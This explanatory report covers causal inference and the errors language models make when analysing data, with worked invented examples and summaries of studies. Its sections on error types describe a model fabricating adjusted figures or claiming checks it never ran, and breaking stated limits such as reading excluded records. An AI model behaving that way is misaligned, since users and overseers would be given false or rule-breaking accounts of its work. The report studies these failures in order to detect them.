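# Causal confusion and constraint violation in language models performing quantitative analysis

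## What analysis tasks ask of a model and three ways it can fail

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request. Companies and researchers now give these models data files and ask questions such as what happened to revenue, whether a treatment worked or which option to choose. Two errors in this work are hard to see in a finished report. Causal confusion is presenting an association in data as the effect of an action when the data and the stated assumptions do not support that reading. A constraint violation is an analysis or answer that breaks a condition stated in the task, such as a budget, a date range or a ban on using a certain variable. A third error, which can look the same in the report, is fabrication, which means reporting a number, a source, the content of a file or a completed step that no data or executed work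 produced.

Some companies already routinely use models for analysis. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent*, from January 2026, describes a system that answers employees' questions by exploring the company's data, running queries and writing up the findings. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* reports that a finance analyst who once needed hours to compare revenue across regions now types a question and gets a chart in minutes. One of OpenAI's sample questions asks which taxi routes in New York have the least predictable travel times, and when. Answering this takes only a good description of past trips, but many business questions require working out what an action did or would do.

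### From question to report

Suppose a firm ran a voluntary exercise programme through 2024. It gives a model its personnel files and asks whether the programme reduced sick days, using only 2024 records. The model first has to interpret the question by deciding whose sick days to examine and what to compare them with. It then chooses rows and variables, deciding, for example, whether to include an employee who left in March and whether to count a day at home with a sick child. Next it picks a method, such as a difference between two averages or a regression (a formula that relates sick days to several variables at once). It writes and runs code to carry out the method, then states a conclusion, usually with a recommendation.

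*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a set of test tasks for models that analyse data, describes an analyst's work in much the same order but adds a decision before the estimate. After inspecting the data, the analyst must judge whether they can yield the requested quantity, and then either estimate it or decline. Declining because the data cannot yield the quantity is called abstention. For the firm, a correct report might give no estimate of the programme's effect and instead explain why the 2024 records cannot supply one.

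Models do this work under different arrangements. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them. In one, the model answered directly from the raw data, and in the other, it wrote code for a statistical analysis and then interpreted the results. A model can also work as an agent, using tools in steps. It runs a command, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next command. In CausalDS, the agent types commands into a shell, the text interface of a computer, inside a sealed environment without network access, and saves its answers in files for a grading program.

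The execution log is the part of an agent's record that contains the code it ran, the data it read and the output it received. Developers also use the terms trace and transcript, which usually cover more. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, the company's dashboard shows the recorded inputs, outputs, duration and status of each step. An Anthropic engineering post of January 2026 distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent that books flights may end by writing that it has booked one, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

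The same separation applies inside a transcript of a data analysis, which contains both output from the computer that executed the code and text the model wrote, including its account of what it was doing. If the model writes that it has checked for duplicate rows, the statement is weak evidence of a check unless the execution log also contains code that performed one.

### Observing and intervening

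Say that employees who joined the firm's programme averaged 4 sick days in 2024 and the others averaged 7 (all figures for this firm are invented). The gap of 3 days is a fact about the people the firm observed. Whether the programme produced it is a further matter, since employees chose for themselves whether to join. Suppose that fitter employees joined more readily, and that the personnel files contain nothing about fitness. With that missing variable filled in, the picture could be this:

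| | Joined | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Fit before the programme | 240 employees, 3 sick days each | 140 employees, 3 sick days each |
| Less fit before the programme | 60 employees, 8 sick days each | 560 employees, 8 sick days each |
| All | 300 employees, average 4 | 700 employees, average 7 |

The programme made no difference for either fit or less fit employees. The gap in the bottom row exists because 80% of the joiners were fit, compared with only 20% of the others. Fitness is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces an association between them. Du and colleagues take their title from the textbook case, in which hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings.

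Observing means looking at the employees who happened to join. Intervening means setting, by action, who joins. The notation do(X = x) marks the second. Write Y for sick days and X = 1 for joining. The average among employees whom the firm observes to have joined is E[Y | X = 1] = 4. If the firm enrolled all 1,000 employees, 380 of them fit and 620 less fit, the average would be

E[Y | do(X = 1)] = 0.38 × 3 + 0.62 × 8 = 6.1,

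and it would also be 6.1 if the firm enrolled nobody. The difference between those two averages is the average treatment effect, the mean change in the outcome if the whole population switched from untreated to treated. It is zero in this firm, while the difference between the observed averages is minus 3. The calculation needs a column that the firm does not have, and it assumes that fitness is the only thing that influences both joining and sickness. An effect is identifiable when the distribution of the observed data and the stated causal assumptions are enough to compute it.

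Something similar happened in a real trial. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) recruited 4,834 university employees and randomly selected 3,300 who could join a wellness programme. The programme began with a health screening and a questionnaire on habits, and later offered classes in fitness, weight management and other subjects. Among the employees with access, those who completed the screening and questionnaire spent about $137 a month less on medical care in the first year than those who did not. In the randomised comparison, the estimated effect of taking part was an increase of $18 a month, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For gym visits, the first comparison gave a difference of 3.5 more days a year, and the randomised one gave 0.1 fewer.

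The participants had already been spending about $115 a month less before the programme began. Adjusting for background variables that the researchers' procedure selected from a large set only reduced the $137 gap to $104, so controlling for many variables may not prevent this error. Neither method found a significant effect on sick leave. The eventual participants had taken slightly more sick leave beforehand, so the selection effect was in the opposite direction from the one in the invented firm.

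The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions of this kind into three levels in his note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. The lowest level, association, covers what one observation lets us infer about another, P(y | x), such as whether employees who joined take fewer sick days. The second, intervention, covers what would follow from an action, P(y | do(x)), such as how many sick days employees would take if the firm enrolled everyone. The top level, the counterfactual, covers how a case with a known outcome would have gone under different circumstances. For example, if Ana joined and took two sick days, would she have taken more if she had stayed out?

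An answer at a higher level also settles the matching question at lower levels, but the reverse does not hold. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim et al., 2021) presents the result that data from one level almost always leave the levels above undetermined. More rows of the same personnel data would therefore not establish that the observed gap is an effect of the programme. Even a perfect experiment would not settle Ana's case, since nobody can rerun her 2024 without the programme. The boundary between the second and third levels is disputed. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that the two levels differ in a technical sense. This dispute does not concern the step from association to intervention,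 which the firm's question requires.

The levels also show how much the first step of an analysis can affect the answer. "Did the programme reduce sick days?" could mean the effect on the employees who actually joined, which Leban and colleagues place at the third level. It could also be a loose way of asking what enrolling the whole workforce would achieve, which is a second-level question. The two answers differ if the programme helps only the kind of person who signs up for it. A model that picks one interpretation without saying so may give a good answer to a question the firm did not ask.

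### Where each error enters

Causal confusion usually begins when the model interprets the question or chooses a method, but it becomes visible only in the conclusion. The firm's model might compute 4 and 7 correctly, then report that the programme cut sick days by three, which those numbers don't support. A report can also imply causation without using a causal verb. It might state only that joiners took three fewer days, then recommend enrolling the other 700 employees to save 2,100 days a year, which assumes that the programme caused the difference.

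Now suppose the firm had mentioned that too many people applied, that it drew lots for places, and that the 700 were the applicants who lost. The same gap would then be a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect, apart from the play of chance. This is why the definition refers to stated assumptions as well as data: a reader cannot recognise causal confusion from the table of results alone. (In imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, the term has another use: de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, apply it to a trained policy that relies on a correlate of the right action, such as a driving program that brakes only when the brake light on the dashboard is on.)

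Constraint violations occur mostly when a model chooses rows and variables. For example, the 2023 file is in the same folder as the 2024 file, and the model reads both. Violations can also occur when the model chooses a method, and here the firm's two requirements are in tension. The obvious way to make up for the missing information on fitness is to check how many sick days each employee took the year before. This may bring the model closer to the true effect, but it breaks the firm's condition. The firm may have had a reason that it did not mention. Perhaps it changed its absence system in January 2024, and the older figures count half days differently. A model can respect both the question and the limit by reporting the gap, explaining why the 2024 records do not show what caused it, and adding that earlier records might help if the firm is willing to lift the restriction. Using the 2023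 file and admitting it in the report is still a violation, though one the firm can see.

A model can fabricate a result when it should be running code, or later, when it writes the report. For example, the report may give a difference of 2.6 days "after adjustment for age and department" when the model never ran an adjustment, or it may cite a staff survey that isn't in the folder. The 2.6 would be a fabrication even if a real adjustment would have given a similar figure, because the model didn't get it from one. The execution log is the natural place to check where a figure came from. In the other two errors, the figure normally comes from a real calculation that the model misread or performed on records it should have left alone.

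These errors can occur together. The sentence "after adjustment, the programme cut sick days by 2.6" contains an invented figure and an unsupported causal claim, and replacing the figure with a computed one would still leave the causal claim unsupported.

### Hard, soft, stated and implied constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that an answer must meet to be acceptable. A preference, or soft constraint, can give way to another goal, though this counts against the answer. "Using 2024 records only" is a hard constraint, so an analysis that includes one month of 2023 fails it, however little that month changes the result. "Keep it to one page if you can" is a preference, and a model that writes a page and a half to explain the problem with fitness has made a defensible choice. The wording does not always show which kind is meant. "We would rather not involve the insurer's data" could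 be either, so a careful analyst would ask whether the data may be used.

Some constraints are stated and others are only implied. The firm did not say that the report must not list employees by name beside their sick leave, but almost anyone in a personnel department would assume this and treat it as a hard constraint. The definition of constraint violation covers only stated constraints because a second reader can check the answer against the wording of the request. To check an implied constraint, the reader must first judge what the user would have wanted, and competent readers can disagree about that.

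It can also be unclear what a stated condition rules out. For example, a record from January 2024 may contain a field for sick days in the previous year. The wording of the request allows the model to use that field, but the model should not use it if the firm meant to exclude figures from the old absence system.

Rules of sound method are separate from constraints set by a user. In one CausalDS task, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. The task asks which observed variables an analyst must *not* adjust for when estimating the effect by adjustment, and it allows the answer that no valid adjustment exists. No user imposed this prohibition, but adjusting for the wrong variable can still distort the estimate, and presenting the distorted estimate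 as an effect is causal confusion. It is also a constraint violation only if the request ruled the variable out, as in "do not adjust for department".

Models also make ordinary arithmetic and coding mistakes. For example, a model may merge two tables so that an employee with two contracts appears twice and her sick days count double, or it may divide by the number of employees in December instead of the average number over the year. Such mistakes form a fourth class, which belongs to the general study of calculation and software errors. This report classifies errors by their result, whatever the cause. If a typo in a date filter lets December 2023 into the analysis, the answer breaks the firm's condition, so the error is a constraint violation even though the model's plan had the right dates.

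## Checking whether the data can answer a causal question

To estimate a causal effect from a data file, an analyst first names the action and the outcome. She then draws the causal relationships she is assuming and works out whether the effect is identifiable under those assumptions. She estimates the effect if it is, and otherwise abstains. The order matters because software will compute a difference between two averages whether or not it answers her question.

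Naming the action takes some care. "The effect of the programme" at the firm offering exercise might mean the effect of enrolling all staff or of offering them all a place, which many might turn down. The notation do(X = 1) also carries an implicit assumption that assigning the value has no side effects of its own. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) state this assumption in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference. A drug, for example, may work differently on a patient who takes it against religious objections. Likewise, the firm would average 6.1 sick days after enrolling everyone only if compulsory exercise has the same effect as voluntary exercise.

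### Drawing the assumed graph

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly influences, with no loops. In the firm's graph, arrows run from fitness to joining and to sick days, and the arrow from joining to sick days represents the effect in question. An arrow means only that a direct effect is possible, and that effect may be zero, so the strong assumptions lie in the arrows the analyst omits. Omitting an arrow from age to joining, for example, assumes that age does not directly affect who joins.

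Most of the causal graph has to come from outside the data. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* (Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues, 2023) advises researchers to build it before the analysis begins, drawing on the literature and on experts in the field. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell show why with a University of Winnipeg study that found a correlation between heavy texting and "shallowness" in teenagers. News outlets took this as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow, but the same correlation would appear if shallow teenagers were more drawn to texting, or if some other factor contributed to both.

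Setting X by action removes the arrows into X from the graph, because X no longer depends on its usual causes. If a city closed its ice cream shops, hot weather would no longer affect ice cream sales but would still affect crime, so crime would not fall. Observing a day with low sales doesn't remove any arrows.

### When adjustment gives the effect

Suppose that Z influences both X and Y, and that nothing else does. An intervention on X leaves two things as they were. The share of people with each value of Z stays the same, since X does not influence Z. People with given values of X and Z also keep the same chance of each outcome, because the process that produces Y has not changed. Once the arrow from Z to X is gone, the people who receive X = x have the same mix of Z as the population. Averaging over that mix gives the adjustment formula:

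P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x), differs only in its weights. P(z | x) is the mix of people who happened to have X = x, and P(z) is the mix in the whole population. The figure of 6.1 sick days came from this calculation, with averages in place of probabilities and fitness as Z. In a randomised trial the two sets of weights are the same apart from chance differences, so the analyst can compare the groups directly.

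Z can also be a set of variables, and a test called the back-door criterion shows which sets are suitable for adjustment. The set must contain no descendant of X, meaning a variable that X influences directly or through other variables. It must also block every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Adjusting for a common cause blocks a path that runs through it, but a collider, a variable that two others influence, blocks a path until the analyst adjusts for it or for one of its descendants.

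The criterion can be met without data on every relevant variable. If an unmeasured taste for sport leads employees to join, but affects their sick days only by making them fitter, adjusting for fitness is enough. The formula requires both treated and untreated people at every value of Z. If no old patient received a drug, the data contain no recovery rate for treated old patients, and the analyst has to extrapolate or restrict the question to young patients.

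A causal effect can sometimes be identified even when the back-door test fails. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes the front-door criterion, which can work despite an unmeasured common cause of treatment and outcome. It applies when the treatment acts entirely through a measured intermediate variable and neither link in that chain is confounded, though researchers can rarely use it. Leban and colleagues note that a complete procedure exists for determining whether observational data identify the effect under any given graph. The analyst therefore needs judgement to choose the graph, but can then work out by calculation whether the effect is identifiable.

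### One table with two answers

Take 2,000 invented patients, half of them treated:

| | Treated | Untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 720 of 800 recover (90%) | 190 of 200 recover (95%) | −5 points |
| Old | 80 of 200 recover (40%) | 400 of 800 recover (50%) | −10 points |
| All | 800 of 1,000 recover (80%) | 590 of 1,000 recover (59%) | +21 points |

Treatment looks 21 points better overall but worse in both age groups. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association appears, disappears or reverses when you divide a population into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early Covid-19 figures, in which the case fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

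If age influences both who gets treated and who recovers, and nothing else does, age meets the back-door criterion. Half the patients are young, so the formula gives

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65,

P(recovery | do(not treat)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725.

The effect is minus 7.5 points. The pooled comparison is wrong in the same way as the firm's, because 80% of the treated patients were young, compared with 20% of the untreated.

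The same counts could come from a study in which the third variable is blood pressure at the end of the study, with the "young" row now holding patients with low blood pressure and the "old" row those with high blood pressure. If the treatment lowers blood pressure and nothing influences both treatment and recovery, no arrow leads into treatment, so no path needs blocking and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). The total effect is then plus 21 points. Adjusting for blood pressure would again give minus 7.5, but this time that would be wrong, because the adjustment removes the part of the treatment's effect that works through blood pressure.

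The plus 21 is a gain of 27 points minus a loss of 6. Treatment raises the share of patients with low blood pressure from 20% to 80%. Among untreated patients, those with low pressure recover 45 points more often than those with high pressure, so the shift adds 0.6 × 45 = 27 points. But treated patients recover less often than untreated patients with the same blood pressure, by 5 points in the low-pressure row and 10 points in the high-pressure row, which subtracts 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points. To read the gain as the effect through blood pressure and the loss as the effect by other routes, the analyst must also assume that nothing else influences both blood pressure and recovery.

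No test on the counts can show which graph is right, because both graphs can produce exactly the same tables. An analyst given only a file with columns named "treatment", "outcome" and "z" could not tell whether the effect is positive or negative. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, credits Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick with showing in 1981 that, for the same data, the combined table can be the right one to use in one context and the separate tables in another. He also proposes a check for sceptics, in which one person writes a simulation and reveals only its causal structure, a second person says which table to trust, and a simulated randomised trial shows whether the second person was right.

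An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that it does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. This is why the reversal seems impossible. A treatment cannot change anyone's age, so one that harms both the young and the old harms patients overall. But it can change who has low blood pressure, so the principle may not hold for subgroups defined by blood pressure. Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about the basic nature of the paradox. Spanos, for example, attributes it to a badly specified statistical model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even on that view, the analyst has to find out whether the grouping variable is a cause or a consequence of treatment. Du and colleagues settle this in advance in their test questions on the paradox by stipulating that the variable is a confounder.

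### Colliders and selected records

Selecting data based on a collider can create an association where none existed. Pearl's example is to toss two independent coins many times and keep only the pairs with at least one tail. In the kept pairs, the second coin always shows tails when the first shows heads, but only half the time when the first shows tails. This association comes entirely from discarding the pairs with two heads.

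An analyst can create a misleading association just by choosing which records to load. In an invented case from Weiskopf and colleagues, medical students look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which are unrelated in the example. Students who use all 10,000 patient charts find a risk ratio of 1.0, meaning that arthritis is equally common with and without gout. The others use only the 1,427 patients of the rheumatology clinic and get 0.11, as if gout prevented almost nine in ten cases of arthritis. Either disease can send a patient to the clinic, and people with neither seldom appear in its records, so clinic patients without gout are likely to be there because of arthritis.

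A random sample of 1,427 charts would probably have shown no link, so sample size was not the problem. Weiskopf and colleagues add that later adjustment cannot repair a study that selected its subjects based on such a collider. The analyst may not know that any selection took place. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in large health studies, where only some people volunteer and some of them later drop out. According to *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, restricting an analysis to people who are in hospital or who took a test can create, shrink or reverse an association, and causal conclusions may then be wrong even for the people in the dataset.

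The firm could have this problem even if it assigned places by a fair lottery. Suppose that its file omits everyone who left during the year, that joining made employees less likely to leave, and that frequent illness made them more likely to leave. Staying is then a collider, and comparing joiners with non-joiners among those who stayed can mislead.

Adjusting for a variable recorded before the treatment can introduce bias, even though the treatment cannot have affected it. In an example from Pearl, one unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and a variable Z, which may precede the treatment, and a different unmeasured factor influences both Z and the outcome. Z is a collider between the two factors, so adjusting for it opens a path that was closed. Leaving Z out is the safe choice here, but an analyst needs the causal graph to see why.

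### What an instrument can and cannot supply

When unmeasured confounding rules out adjustment, an instrument may help. An instrument is a variable that shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no unmeasured cause with the outcome. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) credits an early and influential use to Philip G. Wright, who in 1928 wanted to know how tariffs affected the production and import of agricultural products.

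Suppose the firm invites employees by lottery and only those invited may join. Of those invited, 40% join. The invited group averages 5.6 sick days and the uninvited group 6.0. If an invitation affects sick days only by leading people to join, the difference of 0.4 days comes entirely from the 40% who joined, so the programme reduced their sick days by an average of 0.4 days / 0.4 = 1 day. Fitness doesn't distort this comparison because the lottery spread fit employees evenly across both groups, apart from chance.

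The ratio does not give the average treatment effect, which also covers the 60% who would turn an invitation down. Nobody has ever observed one of them in the programme. Write d for its average effect on them. Across the whole workforce the effect is

0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × d,

which is minus 0.4 days if d is zero, minus 1 if d is minus 1, and plus 0.2 if exercise would give these employees an extra day of injuries. All three possibilities fit the lottery's results equally well.

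We can estimate the average treatment effect if we assume the linear model Y = a + bX + U, where the effect b is the same for everybody and U collects all the other influences on sick days. Because the lottery is unrelated to U, the covariance of the invitation with sick days is b times its covariance with joining, so dividing the first covariance by the second gives b. Then d must also be minus 1, and so must the average treatment effect. This result depends on the assumption of a constant effect, which is doubtful for an exercise programme because joining may affect people who decline quite differently from those who accept.

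A weaker assumption, monotonicity, is that an invitation never makes anyone less likely to join. It supports the narrower claim that the ratio is the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people who join only if invited. The firm's lottery satisfies monotonicity because nobody can join uninvited. If anyone could join, the assumption might fail. For example, 30% of employees might join only if invited, and 10% only if *not* invited. Say the programme saves one sick day for each employee in the first group and four for each in the second, and invitations do not change what anyone else does. Inviting everyone would then change average sick days by −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1 and raise the share who join by 0.2. The ratio would be +0.5 sick days, even though the programme reduces sick days for every employee whose choice the invitation affects.

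In Leban and colleagues' irrigation task, the subsidy is an instrument for irrigation, and soil permeability is the unmeasured confounder. The graph alone does not identify the population's average effect of irrigation on erosion, but the graph plus an assumption that the effect is linear and constant would. On their tasks with discrete answers, the models' most common error was to claim that an effect was identified when the graph did not support this, usually on the basis of an instrument. Selection can also invalidate a sound instrument. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, which covers genetic variants as instruments, explains that conditioning on a collider between an instrument and a confounder can link the two. If both invitations and fitness influenced who stayed with the firm, the lottery's invitations would no longer be independent of fitness among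 those who stayed.

### Why more rows do not help

With the 2,000 patients, ordinary 95% intervals run from about minus 12 to minus 3 points for the adjusted difference and from about 17 to 25 points for the pooled one. A hundred times as many patients, in the same proportions, would make both intervals ten times narrower but give the analyst no better reason to choose one estimate over the other.

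Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, puts a number on the problem using two structural causal models, which are sets of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes and random disturbance. U and V are independent standard normal disturbances. With a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the models are:

- Model A: X = U, and Y = 0.6X + 0.8V.
- Model B: Y = V, and X = 0.6Y + 0.8U.

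Suppose X causes Y in model A, and Y causes X in model B. In both models, X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6, so the two models produce the same distribution of data. Intervening to set X to 2 raises the average of Y to 1.2 in model A but leaves it at 0 in model B. More generally, these averages are ρx and 0 when X is set to x and the correlation is ρ.

Let T be the estimate that some method produces from the data, and write d = ρx. Because the data have the same distribution in both models, so does T. The average of its mean squared errors in the two models is

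½E[(T − d)²] + ½E[T²] = E[(T − d/2)²] + d²/4 ≥ d²/4.

The larger of two errors is at least as large as their average, so the worst-case squared error cannot fall below (ρx)²/4. For ρ = 0.6 and x = 2, this is 1.2²/4 = 0.36. Always answering 0.6 achieves this bound, because the answer is off by 0.6 in both models. An analyst who trusts the regression and answers 1.2 has no error in model A and a squared error of 1.44 in model B. The bound does not depend on the sample size or the amount of computation.

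The same reasoning applies to the table of patients. Someone who had to give a single figure without knowing what the third variable was could minimize the worst-case error by answering plus 6.75, halfway between minus 7.5 and plus 21. That answer would be off by 14.25 points under either graph.

Emadi presents the bound as an application of a known result and does not claim that it limits language models in general. The bound applies to an analyst who has nothing except the data. A language model may have learned from its training text that X comes before Y, or may know of an experiment, and either could rule out one of the two equations for the real case. Looking up an experimental report might also settle the question, whereas another million rows from the same source would only refine the estimate of ρ.

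### Estimating or abstaining

If the effect is identifiable, the analyst estimates it and reports the causal graph she used. Readers need the graph because the usual interval around an estimate accounts only for sampling error. For example, if the estimate is minus 7.5 points, with an interval from minus 12 to minus 3, that range doesn't include any uncertainty about whether age was the only confounder.

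If the effect is not identifiable, the analyst does not commit to one figure, but she can still report what follows from each graph she considers plausible. Sometimes she can also give limits on the effect that need no graph. Suppose that nobody had recorded the third variable for the 2,000 patients. If all of them had been treated, the 800 treated patients who recovered would still have recovered, and so would anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 untreated patients. Recovery would therefore have been between 40% and 90%. The same reasoning puts recovery without any treatment between 29.5% and 79.5%, so the effect lies between minus 39.5 and plus 60.5 points. For a yes-or-no outcome, such limits always span 100 points and include zero, so they can never show on their own whether a treatment helps. To narrow them, the analyst needs an assumption she can defend or a different kind of data,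 such as a trial.

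## Why models read causes into correlations

A model trained on many statistics textbooks may still report that a firm's exercise programme cut sick days by three when the data show only a correlation. Researchers have offered several explanations. The model may repeat causal facts from its training text instead of working from the data, or accept a causal link because two things are close in meaning. It may have learned from human authors to overstate findings, or it may misestimate how common things are. Observational data in the prompt may lead it to overlook better evidence, and the user's wording may push it towards the answer the user seems to want. Several of these factors could affect the same report.

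Each explanation is itself a causal claim, and the explanations rest on different kinds of evidence. Researchers have run experiments on the data and the wording in a prompt, changing one thing and recording how the answers change. The evidence on closeness in meaning, model size and the influence of human writing is mostly associations across questions, models or documents. The explanation based on weak knowledge of frequencies relies on test scores and a mathematical argument.

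### Recall in place of inference

In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues reported, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, that GPT models did well on tasks such as saying which of two named variables causes the other. Zečević and colleagues argued the same year, in *Causal Parrots*, that such successes need not involve causal reasoning. People have written down many causal facts, for example that air gets colder with altitude. A model that has learned which words tend to go together can give the right answer because sentences stating it were common in its training text. It is then reproducing a correlation between pieces of text that happen to be about a cause. On this view, the model should fail when nobody has written the answer down.

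Recall can still be useful. A model that recalls a link between fitness and sick leave supplies part of the causal graph that the firm's file cannot. Epidemiologists also recall that smoking causes cancer rather than deriving it each time. The parrot argument matters most for questions that no text could have answered, such as what effect this firm's programme had in 2024.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco et al., 2024) adapts a task that psychologists use on people. It uses 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patient records in which taking a medicine has no association with recovery. For example, if 40% of patients recover with a pill and 40% recover without it, the contingency, or difference between the two recovery rates, is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The model rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Some prompts named real drugs, such as paracetamol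 for fever, and others named invented ones, such as "Batatrim" for "Lindsay Syndrome".

GPT-4o-Mini gave an average rating of 75 and never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 43 and answered 0 in 12.1% of cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 34 and answered 0 in 28.5%. Carro and colleagues read this as support for the view that models replicate causal language without understanding it. Recall of particular facts explains little here, because the ratings from GPT-4o-Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied little between real treatments and invented ones such as Batatrim, which no training text would describe. A general expectation that medicines work would fit those two models' ratings better. Only Gemini's ratings varied much with the type of name.

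The format may have raised the scores. The models had to reply with only a number, on a scale that labelled 50 "quite effective", and Carro and colleagues accept that a measure designed for people may not suit models. Zero is also the right answer only if there was no confounding. If doctors had given the treatment to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped. Still, nothing in the records supports a score of 75, and a model that gives one is inferring an effect from data that show no correlation.

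### Closeness in meaning

Two statements on the same subject often share vocabulary whether or not one explains the other, so a model that tracks relatedness may mistake a shared topic for an explanation. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tests for this with 3,008 questions from school materials for grades 9 to 12. Each question pairs an assertion with a reason, and the task is to decide whether the reason causally explains the assertion. In one pair, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the reason is that the medulla oblongata regulates coughing and sneezing. Both statements are true and concern the brain, but the reason does not explain the assertion.

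In 1,177 questions both statements are true and the reason explains the assertion. In another 718 both are true and it does not. One of the statements is false in the remainder. Liu and colleagues tested 21 openly available models from five families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers set in training. These are the results for the smallest and largest model of each family when both statements were true:

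| Model | Accepts real explanations | Rejects false ones | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| LLaMA 3.3, 70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 27% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 79% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 85% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4, 4B | 78% | 65% | 0.43 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 78% | 78% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 90% | 36% | 0.32 |
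| Gemma 3, 27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient compares a set of yes-or-no answers with the truth. It is 1 when every answer is right, −1 when every answer is wrong and about 0 when the answers bear no relation to the truth. Accuracy would flatter a model that always said yes, since it would be right on 62% of these pairs. With TP and TN for correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN for wrong ones, the coefficient is

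(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN)].

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted 938 real explanations and missed 237. It rejected 546 false ones and accepted 169. Its coefficient is therefore

(938 × 546 − 169 × 237) / √(1,175 × 715 × 1,107 × 783) ≈ 0.55.

No model scored higher than 0.55 on these pairs. Across all the questions, including those with a false statement, the best score was 0.66. Liu and colleagues tested 21 models, none of which had more than 72 billion parameters or was a leading commercial model, so other language models may score higher.

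They also report that models move from excessive scepticism to excessive permissiveness as they grow. The LLaMA and Qwen2.5 results fit this pattern, but the Qwen3 and Gemma models tended to answer yes even at the smallest sizes, and the larger Phi-4 model got better at rejecting false explanations without accepting more real ones. Calling the smallest LLaMA model sceptical also gives it too much credit, because it said no to nearly everything and its coefficient of about zero means that its answers had no connection with the truth.

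Liu and colleagues measured closeness in meaning with a separate model that turns each statement into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Among the false explanations, the average similarity was 0.580 for pairs that Qwen3 14B wrongly accepted and 0.547 for pairs it rightly rejected. The gap is less than half the standard deviation within either group. Reliance on similarity would produce such a gap, but pairs that are close in meaning may also be harder to judge for other reasons, for example because one statement nearly explains the other. An experiment could test this by rewording the same pair to change its similarity but not its logic.

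A quarter of the questions come from mathematics, where a reason can explain why an angle is 110° without causing it. None of the questions involves a data file. If the same habit carries over to data analysis, a model would probably accept that exercise cut sick days more readily than it would accept that membership of the firm's choir did, even if the tables showed the same numbers.

### Overstatement in human writing

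Human researchers also describe correlations as causal. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, from 7 October 2026, describes a study led by Calvin Isch and Timothy Dörr of causal wording in cross-sectional social science research. Cross-sectional studies measure their subjects at a single point in time, so they seldom show which of two things came first. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, the research covered 194,631 articles, and an average of 46% used causal language in the title or abstract. The share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. A typical mistake is to find slightly higher anxiety among the heavier social media users in a sample, then write that social media causes anxiety.

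In the researchers' experiments, readers more often believed that a finding was causal when the abstract used causal phrasing, though the effect weakened when the abstract clearly labelled the study's design. When the researchers asked language models to simplify a study or explain its practical implications, the models often made a correlational finding sound even more causal. Other prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts.

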